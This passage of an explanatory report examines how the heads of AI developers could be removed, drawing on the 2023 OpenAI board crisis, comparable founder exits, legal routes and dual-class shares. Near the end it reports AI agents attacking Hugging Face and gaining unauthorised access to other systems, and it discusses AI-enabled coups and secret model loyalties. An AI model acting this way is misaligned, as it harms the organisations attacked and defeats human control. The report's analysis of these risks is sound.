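Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal put the deal in doubt. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that it was back on track as soon as Altman returned, and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. The independent directors held no OpenAI equity, which kept them free of one conflict of interest but also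 meant they were asking employees to bear a loss that the directors would not share.

On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

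### What the court record added

Much of the evidence became public through Musk's lawsuit. His lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case, which the judge dismissed in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU's *Live updates*). But the sworn testimony is much more informative than anything the board published in 2023.

The directors mainly complained that they could not trust what Altman told them. McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She and Toner had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. Altman said that the board had discussed a chat product for months but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release.

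Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman attributed the dispute partly to misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The deposition also showed weaknesses in the board's preparation. Sutskever had relied on Murati for much of the memo. He had not spoken to several people it named as witnesses, and he knew of no other director who had. He said that speaking to them "didn't occur" to him. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation, and he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Murati's later testimony suggests that the central accusation had some basis, but in 2023 the board could not have cited an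 inquiry that had tested it.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under a deal that Altman helped to negotiate, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive whom it could also have kept. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and criticised the directors for acting without first conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or hearing Altman's side.

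Other exhibits show how much Microsoft influenced the new board. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. Its contract gave it approval rights over some major decisions, such as restructuring or a merger, but not over who ran the company. Even so, Altman discussed board candidates by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives while he negotiated his return. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined, according to a second GeekWire report. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who became a director in March 2024 and still sits on both of OpenAI's boards.

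Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. Legally it could have, and Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Summers became a director even though Microsoft's president had called him "too risky". But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and was offering jobs to all its staff.

### Why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's directors never lost their legal power. After the vote the board had four members, so the other three could still outvote Sutskever when he changed sides. OpenAI had no shareholders who could replace the directors. If they had refused to resign, nobody could have forced them out without going to court.

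If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have been left in control of a company with hardly anyone in it, while Altman continued the same work under a board that the nonprofit could not influence. Toner told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This is defensible if stopping the work makes the world safer, but much harder to defend if the work moves elsewhere. Sutskever testified that he supported Altman's return, which he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the company would be destroyed.

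A lasting removal would have needed several things that the board did not have:

- **A successor who wanted the job on the board's terms.** Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but by Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back. Shear arrived from outside and had no following among the staff.
- **A reason that others could assess.** Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and one sentence about his candour.
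- **Support from Microsoft, or at least its neutrality.** Microsoft's offer turned a threat to resign into a fairly safe choice for staff.
- **Better timing.** The share sale was expected to close within weeks. After it had closed, employees would have had some of the money in hand and a little less to lose.

Sutskever also misjudged his colleagues. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

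However, the board might not have been able to prepare better. Warning Microsoft, briefing senior staff or commissioning an inquiry would have alerted Altman, who could then have organised his supporters before the vote. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, so he needed to win over only one of them. The secrecy that made the vote possible also left the directors with almost no allies afterwards. WilmerHale's criticism rests on the assumption that a board can investigate openly. A board that is less afraid of its chief executive can do so, but it probably has less need to dismiss him.

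### Uber, WeWork and Stability AI

Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 after months of scandal. A former engineer had published an account of sexual harassment at the company, Google's self-driving car unit had sued it over trade secrets, and senior executives were leaving. Five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, sent two partners to his Chicago hotel with a letter demanding that he resign, and he agreed that evening.

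Benchmark later said that Kalanick held about 10% of the stock and about 16% of the votes. Other early insiders with supervoting shares had usually sided with him, and he had the right to fill three seats on an eleven-member board. The five investors together had about 40% of the votes. Neither side could be sure of winning a vote, and a public fight would have damaged a company in which Kalanick owned a stake worth billions.

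Uber still had around $7 billion in cash, so its need for money mattered less to Kalanick's departure than to whether that departure lasted. Kalanick stayed on the board, and in September he appointed two new directors without consulting the others. Within days the board agreed to abolish supervoting shares, a change tied to an investment by the Japanese group SoftBank. Kalanick voted for the change and later sold part of his stake to SoftBank. By then Uber had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.

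Adam Neumann had far more formal power at WeWork, which rented out shared offices. When the company filed to go public in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each and gave him a majority of the votes, so he could have dismissed the whole board. Under the terms in the filing, his wife would have a role in choosing his successor if he died or became incapacitated.

WeWork had lost nearly $2 billion in 2018 and needed the listing. Banks had promised it a $6 billion loan, but only if it first raised at least $3 billion from new shareholders. Prospective investors disliked the losses and Neumann's control, and WeWork's expected valuation fell from $47 billion to perhaps $15 billion or less. Cutting his votes to ten per share did not save the offering. SoftBank, the largest investor, turned against him, and on 24 September he stepped down as chief executive.

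In October 2019, with WeWork weeks from running out of cash, SoftBank agreed to a rescue that ended Adam Neumann's control of the company. He left the board in return for a package worth up to about $1.7 billion, some of which SoftBank later refused to pay. Investors could not remove a founder with a majority of the votes, so they had to buy him out. He accepted because his votes would have been worth very little in a bankrupt company.

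The closest parallel in AI is Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024. The investment firm Coatue had urged him to resign the previous autumn, complaining about the company's finances and the loss of staff. He said that he still held the controlling votes and was leaving to work on decentralised AI. But several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had just left, and the company was struggling to pay for computing power. Three months later new investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of debt. Investors clearly put substantial pressure on Mostaque, but it is hard to tell how far he resigned because of that pressure rather than for the reason he gave.

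| Founder | Formal position | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | One of six board votes, no shareholder votes | Staff and Microsoft, in his favour | Back in five days |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | About 16% of the votes, and usually allies | Scandal, and investors with about 40% of the votes | Resigned for good |
| Adam Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | A majority of the votes | A failed listing and a shortage of cash | Resigned, then sold his control |
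| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI, 2024 | Controlling votes, by his account | Unpaid computing bills, departing staff, investors | Resigned |

### How often do boards replace a poor performer?

Studies of large numbers of companies are a better guide to how often founders are removed than famous dismissals are, because the many founders who stay get less coverage.

*Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), by Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, compares how often chief executives of listed American companies left after good and bad performance. Firms rarely admit to dismissing anyone, so the paper does not sort departures into forced and voluntary ones. It counts the excess departures after bad performance as ones that better results would have prevented, and these made up 38% to 55% of all departures. Boards therefore act on poor results much more often than the small number of announced dismissals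 suggests.

Supervoting shares seem to weaken that response. In *What's in a vote?* (2008), Scott Smart, Ramabhadran Thirumalai and Chad Zutter followed American companies with one or two classes of shares for at least five years after they listed. Some kinds of chief executive turnover were less common at the companies with two classes, and turnover there was less sensitive to performance.

The comparison does not prove that the extra votes caused the difference, because founders who insist on supervoting shares may also be more determined to stay, or harder to replace. Both studies measure performance mainly by financial results, so they provide little evidence about whether a board would dismiss someone who was making money while taking dangerous risks. OpenAI's directors acted when the company was growing extremely fast, which is partly why they found so little support.

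### Would a shortage of cash work at an AI developer in 2026?

The pressure that removed Neumann works only when a company needs money soon and investors can refuse to provide it. Few of the largest developers are in that position. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have very profitable businesses outside AI. Meta turned to outside investors in 2026, but it could cut its spending if they demanded Zuckerberg's departure. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and DeepSeek raised so much that its investors accepted having no votes.

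OpenAI is more exposed to investors because it has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and a listing in 2027 would be one way to help pay for its growth. Investors who disliked Altman could refuse to buy the shares, as investors did at WeWork. For now, they would be more likely to use that power to protect him. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination", noting that the new board members put the company under more pressure to deliver returns.

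Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it can sell shares to the public as well as to a few large backers. This makes it harder for any single investor to force a change by refusing to invest, although a collapse in the share price would have a similar effect.

The smaller AI startups most resemble WeWork and Stability AI. Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence need repeated funding rounds because training models uses up cash quickly. Mira Murati's reported voting majority on Thinking Machines' board would not protect her if the company could not pay for computing power and investors made her departure a condition of the next round.

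### Who holds informal power?

Staff have the most direct leverage, because an AI developer's value depends heavily on a fairly small number of researchers whom competitors would hire at once. Their leverage is greatest when they act together and have another employer to go to. OpenAI's employees had both advantages in 2023, and the pending share sale gave them a common interest. A planned listing could have the same effect on a larger scale, since OpenAI's valuation was about ten times higher in 2026. Anthropic has given employees a formal vote on certain matters.

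Staff don't always support the founder. At Uber and Stability AI, people left one at a time over how each chief executive ran the company, and their departures weakened him. A board considering a dismissal would want to know whether senior researchers would leave with the chief executive or have been leaving because of him. OpenAI's directors had heard complaints from executives and seem to have assumed that the rest of the staff felt much the same.

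Lenders usually have power only when a borrower is in trouble. WeWork's banks could make their loan depend on the listing, and MPower's lenders obtained a veto over its managers when it ran short of cash. A founder's own loans can matter too. Neumann had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars against his WeWork stock, so the company's falling valuation also threatened his own finances.

Computing suppliers can do more damage than most lenders, because a developer without enough chips can neither train new models nor serve its customers. Two days after the dismissal, Kahn (2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*) judged that Microsoft held the "trump cards" despite having no board seat. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it could threaten to hire OpenAI's staff without losing everything it had paid for. Nadella testified that if OpenAI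 collapsed, Microsoft's position would not "all just disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Suppliers mostly want stability, though. Microsoft now owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and expects to sell it a great deal of computing power, so it would lose heavily by cutting off that supply to force Altman out. Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic, as both suppliers and shareholders without votes. They would probably use their influence against a sudden dismissal, whoever was in the right. Google has its own chips and data centres, and xAI runs large data centres of its own, so an outside cloud company has less power over Pichai or Musk.

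Major customers have less influence, since each can leave but seldom knows what the others will do. They still affect how quickly a board has to settle a dispute. A business that depends on one model may start testing another within days if it fears that the developer is about to collapse, and it may not return afterward. Nadella spent part of that November weekend assuring Microsoft's customers that services built on OpenAI's models would continue.

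## Can a court, regulator or government remove a chief executive?

American courts can force out a chief executive or director in a few situations, most of which involve fraud, disloyalty or the misuse of a charity. But no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union lets a regulator dismiss the head of an AI developer, even if its models are dangerous. These are the main legal routes in the United States:

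| Route | Who can start it | What they must prove | How long it tends to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on running a public company | The federal securities regulator | Securities fraud, and unfitness to serve | Weeks with a settlement, years without one |
| Court removal of a Delaware director | The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf | A previous conviction or judgment, bad faith, and a threat of irreparable harm to the company | Years, because it takes two cases |
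| Court removal of a charity's directors | Usually a state attorney general | A serious breach of the directors' duties | Several years if the directors fight it |

### Bans on running a public company

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can ask a federal court to ban someone from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Investors cannot ask for a ban. The SEC must show that the person broke the main anti-fraud rules, usually by knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about something important, and that this conduct makes them unfit to serve. The judge decides how long the ban lasts, and can make it permanent.

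A federal court's ban would override the clause in SpaceX's charter that protects Elon Musk, because a company's rules cannot permit what a federal court has forbidden. Musk would have to give up his posts whatever the Class B shareholders wanted. But he would keep his shares, so he could still elect the directors who chose his successor. Mark Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta. At Microsoft or Amazon, where the chief executives have very few votes, a ban would take away much more of their power.

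A court ban on running public companies doesn't apply to most private ones. Sam Altman could probably keep running OpenAI under such a ban while the company remains private, but he could not do so after it listed its shares.

Bans also punish dishonesty towards investors rather than recklessness towards the public. A chief executive who told shareholders that a model was safe, knowing that it wasn't, might have committed securities fraud, but one who released the model after describing its dangers accurately would not have.

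### How Musk lost Tesla's chairmanship but kept his job

On 7 August 2018 Musk tweeted that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The SEC (2018) charged him with fraud on 27 September, alleging that he had not discussed specific terms with any potential funder. Dunlop (2018) reported in *Elon Musk to resign as chair of Tesla board but remain CEO* that he faced a possible ban from running any public company.

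Musk blocked a milder settlement before the SEC charged him, according to *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe* (Laursen, 2018). Tesla's shares fell 14%, and two days after the charge he accepted harsher terms. He had to resign as chairman within 45 days and stay out of that post for three years, according to WHYY's *Elon Musk settles with SEC, agrees to step down as Tesla chairman*. He and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla also agreed to appoint two new independent directors and to oversee his posts about the company, but he remained chief executive.

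The SEC separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive at Tesla within eight weeks of Elon Musk's tweet. Tesla's shareholders had rejected a proposal for an independent chairman less than four months earlier.

However, the SEC gave up the ban that would have removed Musk from his more important job, chief executive. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, explained that a company's future success may depend on the skills of particular people. The SEC exists to protect investors, and Tesla's investors would have borne much of the cost of losing Musk. The same reasoning would make the SEC reluctant to remove any chief executive whom investors consider indispensable, as they do several of the people who run AI developers.

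The settlement was also hard to enforce. Within months, the SEC asked a judge to hold Musk in contempt over another tweet. The two sides avoided a ruling by agreeing on a list of topics he could not write about without approval (Hull 2019, *Tesla CEO and the SEC Settle Legal Battle*).

A later case against Musk took much longer and posed less risk to him. In 2022, the SEC began investigating his purchases of Twitter shares, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million over SEC Twitter Stake Case*, and in January 2025 it sued him for disclosing his stake late. Late disclosure is not fraud, so the charge would not have supported a ban.

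In May 2026 the SEC proposed a settlement under which a trust of Musk's would admit nothing. Once the court approved it, the SEC would drop its case against Musk personally. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, said in July that the litigation had "dramatically changed" in May. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners, so the agency's willingness to pursue a well-connected chief executive can change between administrations.

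### When a Delaware court can remove a director

The Delaware Court of Chancery can remove a director under Section 225 of the state's corporate statute, but only if a court in an earlier case convicted the director of a felony connected with their duties to the company or ruled that they breached their duty of loyalty. That duty forbids directors from putting their own interests ahead of the company's.

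The company, or a shareholder acting on its behalf, must then bring a second case and show that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. Harm to the public counts only if it also threatens the company. The first case alone can take years. A shareholder challenged Musk's pay at Tesla in 2018, and the court did not rule until January 2024.

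Section 225 covers directors rather than officers, so Zuckerberg could remain Meta's chief executive even if the court removed him from the board. The section does not apply to SpaceX or Microsoft, which are not Delaware corporations.

Bankruptcy courts have a broader power. Once a company has entered bankruptcy, they can replace its management with a trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, at the request of creditors or the Justice Department's bankruptcy officials. This power is therefore more relevant to a startup that has run out of money than to Google or Meta.

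### What the attorneys general could do at OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce the duties of a charity's directors on the public's behalf. OpenAI is the only leading developer controlled by a charity, so it is the only one where a state attorney general could change who appoints the board.

California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI gives the California Attorney General no power to remove anyone, and it leaves the appointment of the company's directors to the Foundation. Both sides agreed to resolve disputes in San Francisco's Superior Court. If the Foundation broke a specific promise, such as its promise to keep its safety committee's chair off the Group board, the state could ask the court to make it comply. The Attorney General reserved all other legal rights, so he can also sue over broader failures.

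To remove directors of the OpenAI Foundation, California's attorney general would need to show that they had seriously breached their duties to the Foundation and its mission. California law lets an attorney general seek to remove a charity's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. But that rule was written for California corporations, and the Foundation is incorporated in Delaware, so OpenAI could argue that only Delaware law determines who may sit on the Foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general could avoid this problem by suing in the state's Court of Chancery, which has long supervised charities, although there is little precedent for removing the board of one this large.

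The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what such a case might involve. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

These facts may show poor judgement by employees, but a case against the directors would depend on what the directors knew. Delaware courts seldom hold directors liable for failing to prevent harm unless the directors knowingly ignored warning signs or made no real attempt at oversight. OpenAI could also point out that models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, making it harder to single out OpenAI's board.

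Only the Group board can dismiss Altman, so even a successful case would not remove him directly. If a court removed all nine directors who sit on both boards, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could fill the Foundation's vacancies. The new Foundation board could then appoint Group directors willing to dismiss him. A court would be much more likely to remove one or two people, or to order changes in how the Foundation supervises the company.

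In the best-known recent case of this kind, New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group incorporated there as a nonprofit, in August 2020 and sought to remove its leader, Wayne LaPierre. He announced his resignation in January 2024, days before the trial began. That July, nearly four years after the suit was filed, the judge banned him from paid positions there for ten years, after a jury found him liable for misusing the group's money. The evidence included private flights and family holidays, which are much easier to present as misconduct than a disagreement about how to test an AI model.

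### Have any lawsuits tried to remove Altman?

Elon Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. He asked the court to remove both men from their leadership roles and to award about $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that finding in less than two hours on 18 May 2026, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it immediately. They never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The case therefore left open whether a court would remove the chief executive of an AI developer for betraying a charity. Musk's lawyer reserved the right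 to appeal, but the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

An attorney general would have two advantages over Musk. The office supervises charities as part of its job, whereas a private person must first show a right to sue. Musk based his on the $38 million he had given OpenAI. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

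The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charity law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants but not Altman or any other executive, and the remedies in its title do not include a change of leadership. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky conduct. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models while leaving Altman in charge.

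The suit might still produce evidence for a later attempt at removal. California alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If documents showed that the Foundation's directors knew about those incidents and did nothing, the attorney general would have a stronger case against them. He may struggle to get such documents, though. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

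Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing the company of releasing ChatGPT despite knowing that it could harm users. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for the harm. If Florida won, he might have to pay, but he would not lose his job. The state also wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

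### Why bank regulators have more power

AI laws regulate companies and their models rather than the people in charge. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow them. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A fine or order might lead the board to lose confidence in the chief executive, but the Commission cannot dismiss anyone. Governments can also apply informal pressure, as Chinese officials did to Jack Ma, but a chief executive with secure votes may be able to resist it.

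Bank regulators can remove individual managers. In the United States, they can remove a bank's officer or director and ban that person from the industry if they prove three things:

- The person broke the law, engaged in an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank.
- The conduct harmed or endangered the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person.
- The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

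US banking regulators can suspend a bank executive immediately if the bank or its depositors need protection, although the executive can ask a court to lift the suspension. The European Central Bank can remove managers of the large banks it supervises if they no longer meet its suitability standards. It also assesses them when they are appointed.

An equivalent rule for AI could cover a chief executive who is honest with investors but reckless with the public, whom the SEC cannot remove. It would need a definition of an unsafe practice, which is much harder to write for AI than for banking, where regulators have detailed rules on capital and lending. Without a definition, a government could use the rule to remove a chief executive just because it disliked them. Banks also accept close supervision because they need a licence to operate, which AI developers do not need in the United States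 or the European Union.

Even bank regulators often act after the executive has left. John Stumpf stepped down as chief executive of the American bank Wells Fargo in October 2016, after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Regulators banned him from banking for life in January 2020.

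## Should a chief executive be hard to remove?

It makes sense to protect the chief executive of an AI developer from investors, who may object when safety costs them money. Protecting the chief executive from everyone is much harder to defend. A company can protect its chief executive from investors alone by giving the power of removal to people who aren't investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do. But those people may use the power badly, and they may be hard to remove themselves.

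### Does protection help a leader put safety first?

When a chief executive delays a model for extra testing, the company loses revenue immediately, and shareholders never see the accident that the delay may have prevented. If shareholders can dismiss the chief executive after a bad year, releasing the model on time is safer for the chief executive's career. A founder who holds most of the votes can delay the release without risking dismissal by the other shareholders.

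A founder who is hard to remove can also skip testing with little risk of dismissal, and so far there is little sign that secure leaders are more cautious. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Zuckerberg could have kept Meta's pledge without risking his job. Competition, which extra votes don't protect against, seems a likelier explanation than fear of dismissal.

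Anthropic gave up money on principle before its founders had special votes. In February 2026 it refused to let the US defence department use its models without restrictions, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Long-Term Benefit Trust already had the right to elect most of the board, so investors could not easily have punished Dario Amodei, but the trust's directors could have. Although losing one contract was a small sacrifice for a company that had just raised $30 billion, the case suggests that a chief executive who can be dismissed can still turn down money.

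### Can a company resist a hostile buyer without entrenching its leader?

A buyer who cared less about safety could acquire most of a developer's shares, replace the board and take control of its models. A founder with supervoting shares can prevent this.

However, a company can be hard to buy even if its chief executive is easy to dismiss. A foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. As Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, this arrangement deters takeover bids and makes activist campaigns nearly impossible. Novo Nordisk nevertheless replaced its chief executive in 2025, after a steep fall in its share price and talks with the foundation. OpenAI's Class N shares and Anthropic's trust similarly protect those companies from buyers.

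A founder's votes protect the company from a takeover only while the founder opposes it. Musk or Zuckerberg could agree to sell his company to a buyer whom everyone else there considered dangerous.

### What the returns on supervoting shares show

Founders sometimes see the value of a project years before shareholders do. *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) calls this "idiosyncratic vision" and cites a finding that the best-performing 4% of listed companies account for all of the American stock market's net gain since 1926. If unusual founders built even some of those companies, letting shareholders interrupt their work could lose more value than it protects.

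That argument doesn't show how many of the 4% needed a protected founder, and neither do lists of successful companies. *Companies With Dual-Class Share Structure Materially Outperform* (2024), a slide deck, picks out companies such as Meta and Nike where the structure "has worked exceptionally well". Anyone could make an equally impressive list of companies with one vote per share, including Microsoft and Amazon.

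Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has much better evidence. His *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) covers 9,253 American listings from 1980 to 2024. He measures each company's share return from the end of the first day of trading until three years later, or until delisting if that came sooner, and compares it with the return on the whole market and on an established company of similar size and valuation.

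| Companies | Number | Average three-year return | Against the market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several share classes | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, several share classes | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one share class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

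Technology companies with several share classes did 21 points better than those with one, measured against similar companies. In other industries the gap was less than 2 points. These results count against the view that supervoting shares are bad for investors from the start.

The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on extra votes because investors will buy the shares anyway. The two groups of technology companies also tended to list at different times. By Ritter's annual counts, 48% of those with several classes of shares listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of those with one class. A larger proportion of the single-class group listed in 1999 and 2000, just before or during the collapse of internet stocks. Comparing each company with the market or a similar company corrects for only part of this difference. A few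 very large successes can also raise the average, especially in a group of 309.

Three years is also too short to test whether a founder should have control for life. And the figures can't show whether protected founders run safer companies, because a share price reflects harm to the public only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

### Why permanent control gets harder to justify

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it goes public, but they object to making the founder's control permanent. Markets and technology change, and the founder's advantage tends to fade. Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping control, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

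Founders also have a reason to keep control after it has stopped being useful. Suppose a company would be worth $50 billion more if every share had one vote. A founder with 10% of the equity would gain $5 billion from the change. If control were worth more than that to him, he would refuse, and the other shareholders would miss out on $45 billion. If he owned 2%, he would gain $1 billion and would be more likely to refuse.

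Founders can be young when they get this control. Zuckerberg was 28 when Meta listed in 2012 and could plausibly control it for another 50 years. Nobody buying shares that day could have known how good his judgment would be in 2060. Supervoting shares seem to keep founders in the job, according to *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025).

Research on company age mostly supports Bebchuk and Kastiel. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with several share classes had higher valuations than comparable companies when they listed, but that this premium became a discount within about six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found that among companies at least seven years past listing, those with permanent supervoting shares traded at a substantial discount to those whose extra votes were due to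 expire.

*The Demonization of Dual Class Shares*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, defends the structure but concedes that its value may decline after some years. It calls the research "far from conclusive", which is fair, since founders who agree to an expiry date on their control may differ in other ways from those who refuse one. But weak evidence that permanent control will keep working is a poor reason to make such an unusually strong commitment.

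### What a sunset would change

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose longer sunsets than the seven years that the Council of Institutional Investors wants. The extra votes would end after, for example, ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected with the founder voted to extend them. A founder who was still doing well would have a good chance of keeping control.

At Meta, a ten-year sunset on Mark Zuckerberg's guaranteed majority would have led to a vote in May 2022 on whether to extend it. Meta's shares had lost about half their value in eight months, and many investors disliked its spending on virtual reality, so they might well have refused. By October 2024 the share price had roughly tripled, so removing Zuckerberg in 2022 could have been an expensive mistake. But the sunset would have ended only his guaranteed majority. Shareholders would still have had to decide separately whether to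 replace him, and most outside votes supported him as a director even in 2026.

Who can vote on an extension matters, because a founder who could vote on it would approve it. *Extending dual-class stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2024) describes how Delaware courts have reviewed extensions under a strict test of whether they are fair to other shareholders. The Court of Chancery accepted an extension at The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, where independent directors and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders' votes had approved it.

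Sunsets are too slow to deal with most dangers from AI. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. A seven-year sunset at SpaceX would leave Musk's control intact until June 2033. The sunset would help if his judgment declined gradually, but someone would need the power to act much sooner if he were about to release a dangerous model.

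### Will a leader with powerful AI need anyone's cooperation?

Some researchers think AI could weaken the informal checks on leaders, which would make the formal ones more important. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about a small group seizing control of a country, and it includes the leaders of AI projects among those who might try. According to a summary of the paper with the same title, even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced them might obey one person.

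Applied to the head of an AI developer, the argument has four premises:

1. The chief executive currently needs the cooperation of many employees, who can resist dangerous orders.
2. AI systems will be able to do most of those employees' work.
3. The systems will obey the chief executive personally, even against the law or the company's rules.
4. Nobody else will have systems capable of stopping them.

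OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can decide who runs a company when they got the chief executive reinstated after the board fired him. If AI had been doing most of their work, the company could have survived a walkout, and the board's decision might have lasted. A chief executive could therefore be easier to remove if the company depends less on its staff, as long as the board can transfer control of the company's systems to a successor. If the dismissed chief executive keeps control of them, even a valid dismissal may have little effect.

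The second premise is becoming more plausible. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic expects AI to do much of the research and analysis behind its own risk assessments. But a developer also depends on outsiders, including chip suppliers, electricity companies, banks and customers. Seizing a country would take far more. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about armed forces that replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, and no AI developer commands an army.

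It is less certain that the systems would obey one person. Developers generally train models to follow rules that forbid serious harm, so somebody would have to change that training or get around it. Davidson and his co-authors warn that an insider could give a model secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Anthropic has named some safeguards, such as restrictions on unauthorised changes to models and enforcement of its usage rules against staff "up to and including the CEO". But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic presents them only as recommendations for the industry, so it hasn't promised to adopt them itself.

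The fourth premise depends on how long one developer can stay ahead. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* discusses Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic restricted access to in 2026 because of its hacking abilities. According to the essay, competitors, and eventually anyone using open models, are likely to get similar abilities. That would make it harder for one chief executive to dominate everyone else, but it would also let smaller groups carry out serious attacks.

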